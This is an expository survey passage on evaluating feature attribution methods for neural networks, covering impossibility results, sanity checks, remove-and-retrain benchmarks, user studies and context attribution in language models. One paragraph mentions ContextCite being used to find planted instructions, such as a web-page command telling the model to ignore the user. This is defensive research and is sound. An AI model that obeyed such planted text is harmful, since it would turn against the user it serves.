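Attribution methods face limits even when they are not required to satisfy completeness or linearity. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some continuous models, no method can meet two other requirements at once. The scores must point in a direction that would help the person whenever such a direction exists, and they must change gradually from one input to the next, so that similar people get similar advice.

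Suppose a person wants to raise f(x) = x² by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. If x is below −0.75, only moving left works. If it is above 0.75, only moving right works. The advice must therefore be negative on one side and positive on the other, and if it changes gradually, it must pass through zero somewhere in between. At that point the advice is to change nothing, although moving 2 in either direction would raise the output by enough. Counterfactual explanations avoid this failure by jumping from one recommendation to the other. Fokkema and colleagues suggest another solution, which is to give people every direction that would help.

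The conflict arises only at some inputs, such as those near x = 0 here, whereas the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies at any input and in the neighbourhood that someone is asking about. By contrast, *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that however well a simple model fits around one input, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the worst error of the best simple model for the whole network.

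Srinivas and Fleuret had already proved in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) that, for networks made of linear pieces, a complete score generally cannot depend only on the input and the formula for the linear piece containing that input. For example, the first and fourth networks in the table both use the formula x − 1 at the input, but completeness requires scores of 1 and 0 respectively, because their outputs at the baseline differ. Networks without bias terms are an exception, because with a baseline of zero, gradient times input is complete for them and uses only the input and the local slope.

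Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can at once match each model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and avoid ties. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68 per cent. Averaging the scores of many retrained models makes the ranking stable, but interchangeable features then tie. The paper wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues as having proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Shapley values have both properties, and the theorem is about what follows from having them.

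### Changing the scores

One response is to remove the distant baseline. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the features around the input and measures how much the output varies. It then uses the Shapley formula to divide the reduction in variance that comes from fixing each feature at its true value. The scores no longer add up to a difference in output, so the theorem does not apply to them. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the first and fourth networks in the table both get a score of about −0.01, as they should, because they are identical near the input. The flat network gets about 0. But the second network, whose output falls, also gets about −0.01. Variance does not depend on whether the output rises or falls, so this method can help find irrelevant features but cannot be used to work out whether an applicant should raise or lower a feature.

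Another common response is to look at the whole dataset instead of one input, by averaging a feature's absolute Shapley values over many examples and dropping the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a function whose output depends on a feature even though that feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly 0 at every point in the data. The scores use the function's outputs at combinations of values that never occur together, and those outputs cancel the feature's effect.

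To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately, so that one person's income might appear beside another's debt, and compute the scores on the shuffled rows. They prove that if the average absolute score is then small, removing the feature has little effect on the predictions. The guarantee also holds for Kernel SHAP's estimates, however far they are from the true Shapley values. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns the scores at a single input.

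### Querying the network directly

Anyone who can run the network can check whether the output rises when x goes from 2 to 2.1 by running it at both values, without using feature scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from an exact question like this and choosing a method that answers it.

For spurious features, they analyse a method that tries random changes of up to δ in the suspect features and reports an effect if any output changes. It never raises a false alarm, so its specificity is 1. It can miss an effect that occurs only in a small part of the range, but not one in an arbitrarily small part if we know a limit L on how much the output can change per unit of change in the features. For p features, n queries and an effect of at least ε, they give

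sensitivity = 1 − (1 − (2ε / (Lδ))ᵖ)ⁿ

If L is 1, the features change by up to 5 per cent, and an effect of 1 per cent matters, the fraction in the formula is 2 × 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.4. For one feature, five queries find the effect 92 per cent of the time. For a watermark of ten pixels, a single query has a 0.4¹⁰ chance of finding it, or about 1 in 9,500, so a sensitivity of 90 per cent takes about 22,000 queries, which the paper rounds to 20,000. A watermark of 20 pixels would take about 210 million.

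Even these figures can be too low, because the formula assumes the effect does not peak near the edge of the range. If it peaks where all ten pixels have changed by the full 5 per cent, the chance per query can be as low as 0.2¹⁰, and the same sensitivity takes about 22 million queries. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries must grow exponentially with the number of features, whichever queries one chooses. This fits the earlier result that checking whether a set of features fixes a network's prediction is coNP-complete. A method that exploits the structure of a particular network may need far fewer queries, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that existing methods of this kind lack guarantees for specific tasks.

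A loan applicant usually cannot query the bank's model, so the bank would have to do the checking. Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should also state where it holds, on what they call an explanation card. Their example card is for a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, a refused applicant should open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. Any larger amount would also work as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and housing and other loans make no difference. The card also includes a warning that a change in the applicant's job or number of dependants could still lead to another refusal.

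## Testing feature attributions on networks

Two attribution methods often rank the features behind the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which Krishna and colleagues found a median correlation between two rankings below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. We have to check the rankings against the network to decide which one to believe.

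An explanation is faithful if what it implies about the model is true, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that a doctor and a network can reach the same diagnosis in different ways. Suppose a network recognises cancer from a timestamp that one hospital adds to its X-rays. A heat map (an image whose colours show each pixel's score) that highlights the timestamp is then faithful, even though it looks wrong to a person. If the heat map highlighted the tumour instead, it would be plausible but unfaithful.

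Researchers still often measure plausibility. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heat maps gave enough information to understand a network's decision and whether the maps made them trust it. Such ratings can measure which maps people prefer, but not which are faithful.

### A linear model with a known answer

Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows the correct scores for a network. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) therefore started with a linear model, because a method for networks should at least work on the simplest network. They used the earlier example of a signal mixed with noise, in which the model subtracts the second measurement, 5, from the first, 8, to recover the signal, 3. They count (3, 0) as the correct attribution because only the first measurement contains the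 signal.

The gradient gives (1, −1), and gradient times input gives (8, −5). The paper's own method, PatternAttribution, gives (3, 0). It first learns from data how each input varies with the output, much like the correction by Haufe and colleagues.

In a network, PatternAttribution does this for every unit. One version learns a single pattern per unit, and another learns separate patterns for when the unit is on and off. Both solve the linear example. The researchers also tested them on VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They replaced small patches of each photograph with the patch's average colour, starting with the highest-scored patch, and measured the network's confidence. Confidence fell fastest with the two-pattern version, but the single-pattern version did poorly, so a method that works on a linear model may not do well on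 a network.

The test also depends on what we count as correct. A score of zero for the second measurement, like the correction by Haufe and colleagues, correctly shows where the signal is but misses the model's dependence on that measurement. A method that fails this test has failed to find the signal in the data, but it may still be faithful to the model.

### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct heat map. If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, erasing what it learned should change the map. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another from the output to the input, and recomputed the heat map at each stage.

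The heat maps from the gradient and GradCAM changed. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last layer that preserves positions in the image, so it highlights broad regions. Guided backpropagation works back through the network like the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Its maps hardly changed, even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no trained model.

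In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network to memorise them. Such a network performs no better than chance on new images. The gradient maps again changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which someone could mistake for a sensible explanation.

Whether Integrated Gradients passes depends on how the maps are compared. After scrambling, its maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when the comparison included the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. Gradient times input behaved the same way, and a two-pixel image shows how this can happen. If the pixels are 1 (white) and 0 (black) and a linear model's weights are 2 and 3, the scores are (2, 0). If scrambling changes the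 weights to −4 and 1, the scores become (−4, 0). The white pixel's score is still the larger in size, but its sign has changed.

### Objections to the scrambling test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task can make a good method fail the test. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a faithful map might highlight it for both a trained and a random network. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, each image paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object from one particular group, here the espresso. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both objects for a random one. Guided backpropagation therefore passes on these tasks, and the test gives no reason to prefer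 the gradient.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found the opposite problem, that useless maps can pass. A method that outputs random numbers gets an almost perfect score because two random maps never resemble each other. Gradients in deep ReLU networks also look a lot like noise, which may partly explain why they do well on this test.

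Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same after someone scrambles a network's upper layers. Suppose the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake in a photograph. The lake then cannot affect the output, whatever the upper layers do, so a faithful method should give it a low score both before and after the scrambling. In networks with skip connections, which copy values past a layer unchanged, scrambling one layer may also have little effect on the output.

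Binder and colleagues covered parts of images with blurred patches, in order of each part's attribution score. Guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the network better than the gradient and Integrated Gradients did, which reversed the ranking from the scrambling test.

The test remains common, and recent methods have both passed and failed it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for a set of pixels sufficient to preserve what the network computes. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the regions it selected for the trained network and for a fully random one overlapped by only 4 per cent of their combined area. The heat maps of a vision model in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) also changed a great deal under the test. By contrast, SplitLRP, a method introduced in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), ranked pixels almost identically (a correlation of about 1.00) after the last three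 layers of VGG-16 were randomised. The paper cites Binder and colleagues and treats the test as one diagnostic among several. But those three layers turn the network's visual features into a choice of category. A map that does not depend on them may show what the lower layers respond to, but it can hardly explain why the network chose one category over another.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports both kinds of result for a method that explains why a network treats two images as similar or different. Scrambling the network's layers from the top down brought the correlation between the original and new maps close to zero, but scrambling one particular layer by itself left it at 0.92. The high correlation could reflect a fault in the method, or the layer may matter little to the network.

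The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a refined version of the test that averages over noisy copies of the input to get more stable results. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the test to Integrated Gradients on a weather-forecasting network and also compares each attribution map with the raw weather data, which would reveal a method that mostly copies its input.

### Deleting the highest-scored pixels

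A common test of feature attributions assumes that if a feature, such as a pixel, matters to a prediction, deleting it will change the prediction. The test deletes features in order of their scores, and the best method is the one whose order makes the network's performance fall fastest. Zhou and colleagues note that this gives the wrong result when either of two features is enough, as with the two-sensor alarm, because deleting the first changes nothing and so makes it appear useless.

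Deletion also produces images unlike any the network has seen. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured the effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their ResNet-50 network classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But a new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

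They therefore proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Score every pixel of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the highest-scored 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting, and measure their accuracy on altered test images.

A better method should make accuracy fall further when the pixels it ranks highest are deleted. On photographs of everyday objects, birds and food, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than deleting pixels at random, and usually did worse. They also did no better than an edge detector. Averaging gradients with SmoothGrad did not help. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, did far better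 than random deletion.

Retraining fixes the problem of unfamiliar images, but the new network may work differently from the old one. Suppose the original network uses only feature 1, and feature 2 carries the same information. A network retrained without feature 1 can use feature 2 and be just as accurate, so a method that correctly identified feature 1 would score badly on ROAR. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide an effect, and that a fall in accuracy is therefore easier to interpret than no fall. ROAR measures how much information about the label disappears with the deleted pixels, which is only indirectly related to what the original network used.

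Neighbouring pixels are highly redundant, so a retrained network can fill in scattered missing pixels from those around them, but it cannot fill in a solid patch. This gives an advantage to methods whose top pixels form patches. Hooker and colleagues observed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested for this advantage on small colour photographs. GradCAM, whose maps are smooth, did slightly better than the paper's own method, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed their own maps. With Integrated Gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70 per cent of the pixels were removed.

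*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) likewise found GradCAM among the best methods and Integrated Gradients weak, despite the axioms it satisfies. But *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, have a persistent bias towards blurry maps. ROAR was still in use in 2025. A high ROAR score is good evidence that a method finds informative regions, but weak evidence that it picks out the right pixels within them.

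### Planting the answer

We can know which features a network uses if we make all the others useless. To do this, Zhou and colleagues gave every image in a set of bird photographs a random label, so that nothing about the bird could predict it. Then they changed all the images with one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark, blurring part of the image or shifting its colours. A network that predicts these labels accurately must be using the change.

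The random labels are essential. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) had already built a dataset with features of known relative importance and found that some methods gave too much credit to unimportant ones. Zhou and colleagues object that adding a clue to an image does not force a network to use it if other clues are just as good. When they trained a network on an earlier dataset in which the background matched the animal perfectly, it could recognise the right class from either the animal or the background alone.

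For the 70 of the 100 networks that reached an accuracy above 95 per cent, almost all of the attribution should have fallen on the area where the change could appear. None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently put it there. SHAP did best. When the area covered 40 per cent of the image, an average of 69 per cent of SHAP's attribution fell there, compared with the 40 per cent expected from random scores.

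The methods detected the presence of a watermark more easily than its absence, although both were equally informative about the label. SHAP also did better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, which people most need help finding.

Zhou and colleagues then made the original image partly informative again. Suppose 80 per cent of the labels are true. A network that uses only the bird can then be right at most 80 per cent of the time, while one that also uses the watermark can always be right. If the watermark is added before the bird, it raises accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent. If it is added after the bird, it raises accuracy by at least 20 points. The watermark's Shapley value is the average of these two gains, which is at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70 per cent of the credit. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as the birds became more informative, as they should, but its scores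 for the other changes showed no such trend.

The researchers also ran a test on text, giving 12,000 beer reviews random labels and changing every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. They trained a network with attention, a mechanism that gives each word a weight when combining the words of a review. People often read these weights as attributions. The network was over 97 per cent accurate, so it must have used the articles. Yet articles, which made up 7.9 per cent of the words, received only 8.6 per cent of the attention.

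Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the review using only those, did much better. Nearly all of them selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of the review were informative, some models also selected articles from the other half. A rationale model's prediction can depend only on the selected words, but some of those words may have no effect on it.

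Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any attribution method before using it on a real network, by training a similar network that has to use a known feature, such as a watermark, and checking whether the method finds it. This test can expose a method that fails on an easy case, but a method that passes may still fail on the real network, which may use subtler features.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

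The researchers who ran the planted-feature tests knew where to look, but a hospital checking a network for shortcuts usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, arthritis from knee X-rays, and the breeds of dogs. In some training sets, every image of one class had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on this shortcut, they added it to images of other classes. They kept the networks that then switched to the class it had marked in training more than 85 per cent of the time, and compared them with normal networks, which switched less than 10 per cent of the time.

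On tagged images, the heat maps highlighted the tag whether the network used it or ignored it. The table gives the visual similarity between each method's maps and an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Method | Bone age: network uses tag | Bone age: network ignores tag | Dogs: network uses tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
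| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods separate the two kinds of network to some extent for bone age, but hardly at all for dogs, where the gradient's maps fit the tag better when the network ignores it. None of the methods reliably reveals the blurred background.

Someone who does not suspect a tag may have only untagged images, where no map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from normal and tag-reliant networks on such images. For bone age, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for every method except guided backpropagation, where it was 0.75. They conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem. By their own rule of thumb, values between 0.2 and 0.4 indicate weak similarity, so the maps did differ for most methods. But a user with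 one network has no normal network to compare it with, and a difference between two maps would not reveal that a tag caused it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses another measure to compare explanations of normal and shortcut-using networks, and concludes that some may be effective at detecting unsuspected shortcuts.

The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told half of the participants about possible shortcuts. In the other half, people who saw only predictions gave the shortcut-using network a median rating of 4. People who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it a median of 3, compared with 4 for the normal network. The maps may have raised some doubt, but they did not lead people to reject the network. People who saw a ranking of the most influential training examples gave both networks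 a median of 3, so the ranking did not help them tell the two apart.

Only one group rejected the shortcut-using network, with a median of 2. Its members knew about the possible shortcuts and used TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user chooses, such as a hospital tag. But anyone who already suspects a tag can paste it into some images and see whether the predictions change, as the researchers did to verify their networks.

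### Whether explanations help people predict a model

An explanation can be faithful without being useful. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. In their forward test, participants study 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predict its outputs on new inputs. They then study the same examples again, this time with explanations, and repeat the predictions. In their counterfactual test, participants see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed version of the input.

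Hase and Bansal asked people to predict the model's output on examples other than the ones explained, because an explanation often gives away the output. People can also do well in such a study by giving the right answer instead of predicting the model's answer, so the researchers balanced the cases in which the model was right and wrong.

In the study, 32 undergraduates gave over 2,100 responses about two kinds of network, one that classifies film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicts from census-style data whether a person earns more than $50,000. On the income data, people predicted about 71 per cent of outputs correctly without explanations, and LIME raised this by 11 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 20). On the reviews, LIME added only 1 point. In the counterfactual tests, people predicted 63 per cent of outputs correctly without explanations.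 Explanations that showed the most similar typical example, from a network built to classify by such examples, raised this by 9.5 points (interval about 1 to 18).

These were the only two clear improvements among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one at that significance level. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people's ratings of an explanation predicted whether it helped them, further evidence against using plausibility as a substitute.

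In more recent studies, people still predict the model's output. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) counts an answer as right only if it matches the class the model chose, so someone who names the bird's true species gets no credit when the model misidentified it. People were more confident on average when they were right (2.95 on a four-point scale) than when they were wrong (2.32).

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers replace the participants with another model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second network to predict the first one's outputs, and measures how much explanations improve its predictions. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model used as the participant can bypass the explanation. If it does, good predictions do not show that the explanation was informative.

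### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heat maps with training examples. They showed 320 people a photograph, the label a network had given it and the network's confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heat map, and others saw the three training images with the predicted label that were most similar to the photograph, as measured by the network's hidden values. A third of the photographs were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had altered them slightly to make the network fail.

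| What people saw besides label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the network most confident. Separate software produces the heat map of the most prominent object without using the classifier, yet people did about as well with that map as with GradCAM. On ImageNet, the nearest images helped most. If a network calls a bee-eater a lorikeet, for example, pictures of real lorikeets make the mistake easy to see, while a heat map only highlights the bird.

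With dog breeds, the nearest images and Extremal Perturbation both made people less accurate. Most people cannot tell similar breeds apart, and similar-looking pictures may have persuaded them to accept wrong labels. But this depended on the mix of images. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, people shown the nearest images judged the labels correctly for 82.9 per cent of dogs, more than with any other aid. An automatic rule that accepted labels above a certain confidence was correct for 81.1 per cent. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, heat maps also helped. People shown only the confidence were 84.8 per cent accurate, and heat maps raised this to as much as 88.8 per cent.

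Eleven machine-learning researchers took the same test. The six who saw nearest images averaged 76.7 per cent, and the five who saw GradCAM maps averaged 68.0 per cent. These results agree with the main study, but the sample is small.

This test measures whether an explanation helps someone judge a label, which an unfaithful explanation could also do. The nearest images may help simply because they show people what a lorikeet looks like. The network does not compute its answer from those images, and the experiment did not test whether they had influenced its training.

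Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether a test that takes less effort could predict these results. Localisation tests measure how well a heat map overlaps a box that people have drawn around the object. The overlap was at best weakly correlated with people's accuracy (0.22 for GradCAM on ImageNet) and otherwise nearly unrelated to it. Researchers still use localisation; for example, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses it to compare models of different sizes. Because the correlations are so weak, we cannot infer from that paper's result that explanations of larger models are no more useful to people.

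A heat map's usefulness also depends on the task. The largest of these studies, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), tested attribution methods with 1,150 people in three realistic scenarios. How much a method helped people understand the system varied widely between scenarios, so a method that helps in one may not help in another.

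## Feature attribution in language models

The image and table classifiers tested so far had a fixed list of input features and one output to explain, but a language model that writes a paragraph has neither. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects one, and runs again on the text with that token added. Each token it produces is therefore an output at one step and an input feature at every later step.

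Suppose a model is translating "The dog is black" into French. It has written "Le chien est" and now adds "noir". The word "black" in the prompt accounts for the meaning of "noir", but "Le chien est" also makes the word more likely, because an adjective often follows it. Nguyen (2026) uses this example in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* to argue that attribution scores for such a model have no definite meaning until someone specifies the question, including which output the scores explain, which features can receive credit and what stays fixed.

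### Credit for the model's own tokens

Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to short answers that the language model OLMoE gave to 120 factual questions. Formatting markers received 36 per cent of the attribution, which went mostly to a single marker with no content at the start of the text. The tokens the model had already generated received 29 per cent, the question 25 per cent, and the general instructions 10 per cent.

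These scores can mislead someone trying to trace an invented fact in a summary. The summary's earlier tokens may get most of the credit even though the model wrote them because of the source document. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the document played little part.

To score only the prompt, we can keep the generated tokens at their actual values and move just the prompt from the baseline to the input. The generated tokens then score zero, and the ranking of the prompt tokens changes. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same. The new scores still leave out any influence the prompt had through the tokens already generated.

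The ranking also depends on which number we explain. A language model gives each candidate token a raw score and then converts these scores into probabilities. A prompt word that raises every candidate's raw score by 1 gets credit if we explain the raw score of "noir", but none if we explain its probability, because the probability stays the same. Nguyen compared rankings for the raw score, the probability and the logarithm of the probability, and found correlations between 0.47 and 0.62.

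### Models that switch between sub-networks

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In some of its layers, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and combines their outputs. This routing breaks the completeness of Integrated Gradients, which relies on the output changing continuously between the baseline and the input.

Suppose a model has one feature, x, and a router that selects an expert that outputs x when x is below 1 and another that outputs x + 3 when x is 1 or more. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 5. The slope is 1 on both sides of the switch, so Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 2. It leaves out the other 3 points because they come from the jump, which has no gradient.

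In Nguyen's experiment, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output was 56 per cent of that change with 20 points on the path, 121 per cent with 50 and 47 per cent with 200. Adding points did not reliably shrink the gap. Nguyen then made the router use the same experts along the whole path as it had selected for the real input. The gap fell to 37 per cent with 50 points and 17 per cent with 200.

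This repair works in the small example. With the second expert fixed, the output at the baseline is 3, so the score of 2 equals the whole difference between 3 and 5. But fixing the expert also made that difference smaller. The scores now measure only how the features affected the output given the experts, and omit the 3 points that came from selecting a different expert.

An incomplete attribution can still rank tokens usefully. When Nguyen deleted tokens in order of their scores, the ranking beat random orders for 91 per cent of the generated tokens, and the size of the completeness gap was a poor predictor of how well the ranking did. Nguyen also points out that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes completeness, so it does not cover Integrated Gradients on this model. The theorem therefore does not prove that these scores can fail, but that is not a reason to trust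 them.

### Removing parts of the context

People often give a language model documents to work from, known as its context, and want to know which passages led to a statement in the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapt LIME to this question:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and remove each one with probability one half. Repeat this to get, say, 32 shortened contexts.
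2. For each shortened context, compute the probability p that the model would produce the original statement. This takes one run and does not require a new answer.
3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sources are present, with a penalty (LASSO) that sets most weights to exactly zero. The weights are the attribution scores.

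Thirty-two runs can be enough for a context of 98 sentences because a statement usually depends on only a few of those sentences. If k of d sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly as k × log d. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, two sentences mattered. The effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, so the linear model predicted the outputs well.

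On question answering and news summaries, ContextCite generally matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients or similarity in meaning. Removing its highest-scored sentences lowered the statement's probability more, and its weights better predicted the effects of random removals. It also helped find planted instructions, such as a command in a web page to ignore the user. The planted text got the highest score in over 95 per cent of successful attacks. In one apparent failure, the top score went to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, but the model refused to summarise that article even without the planted text.

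Later methods need less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing each source separately, partly by using a smaller model to discard unpromising sources. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) builds the linear model from the language model's attention weights.

In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) reduce the attention to many sources at once, by small random amounts, and use the output's derivatives to estimate the effect of removing each source completely. They guarantee that if the effects of higher-order terms shrink fast enough, the number of runs depends on the accuracy wanted and not on the number of sources. They tested this on one prompt, which contained 12 passages and a question about a coating that turns blue when heated. The higher-order effects did shrink, but only after they had set aside the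 passage with the answer and measured its effect directly. One prompt with its most important passage set aside is little evidence that these effects shrink fast enough in long documents.

### When the linear fit fails

A linear model cannot describe sources that repeat each other. Suppose two sentences both give the birth year that appears in an answer. The log-odds from step 3 are 4 if at least one sentence is present and −2 if neither is. A linear fit to the four combinations, without the penalty, gives each sentence a weight of 3:

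| Sentences present | Actual log-odds | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | −0.5 |
| One | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both | 4 | 5.5 |

The fit predicts a drop of 3 points when one sentence is removed from the full context, but the actual drop is zero. The weights shrink as the number of copies grows. With five copies, a sentence matters only when a random removal has taken out the other four, which happens one time in 16, so each gets a weight of 6/16, or 0.375. A reader might dismiss all five, although removing them together causes a drop of 6 points.

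*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes crediting each source only for information that the rest of the context lacks. In its example, someone asks three people for directions to a café, and two say to turn left. The paper says an explanation should credit the first of these two and give the second almost nothing, but under its own theorem exact duplicates both score zero. The method keeps repetition from inflating a source's importance, but it can also hide the advice that the person followed.

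Sources can also depend on each other without repeating anything. In "not bad", neither word has a fixed effect on whether a review sounds positive. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) replace the linear model with many small decision trees, fitted one after another, and read the interactions from them. Trees suit the task because strong interactions tend to build on smaller ones. On two tasks, when a group of features ranked among the strongest interactions, over 80 per cent of the groups formed by removing one feature did too. Across four datasets, the trees predicted the language model's output about 15 to 25 per cent better than the linear fit, which stopped improving as the number of runs grew.

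Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest checking the weights by keeping a few shortened contexts out of the fit and seeing whether the weights predict their outputs. In their tests the fit was worse for single words than for sentences, perhaps because words depend more on each other. The check does not detect removals that change the meaning of what is left. If a context says that John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco, deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

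### What a low score means

A passage can support a statement and still score close to zero because the model learned the same fact in training and would have made the statement anyway. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by training models further on cybersecurity documents and comparing how passages ranked before and after. For Llama 3 8B, the two rankings had an overlap of 0.36 to 0.43 for four attribution methods, where 1 means identical.

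Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should give the same ranking before and after the model learns a passage's content, since the passage supports the answer either way. But ContextCite measures what caused the statement, and a model that has learned a fact may depend less on the passage, in which case the scores should change. The experiment does show that we can't use a low score to dismiss a passage as evidence. They also tried to use the scores to tell whether information came from the context or from training, and concluded that the methods cannot simply be adapted to do this.

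The model's earlier sentences can also cause a low score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When we attribute the second sentence, the first stays in place, so removing the birth year from the context may change almost nothing.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) takes the credit given to earlier generated sentences and reassigns it to the prompt sentences that influenced them. Suppose the birth-year source has an 80 per cent share in the first generated sentence, and the second sentence is attributed 70 per cent to the first and 10 per cent directly to the source. The source's total share in the second sentence is then 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66, instead of 0.1. In tests that deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores, the total scores did better than the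 direct scores in all 80 comparisons, across five attribution methods and three datasets.

Walker and Ewetz keep the sums stable by replacing negative scores with zero and making the shares for each generated token or sentence add up to 1. As a result, the prompt always ends up with the full credit, even for a fact that the model learned in training. A sentence that made the answer less likely gets no direct credit, the same as one that had no effect.

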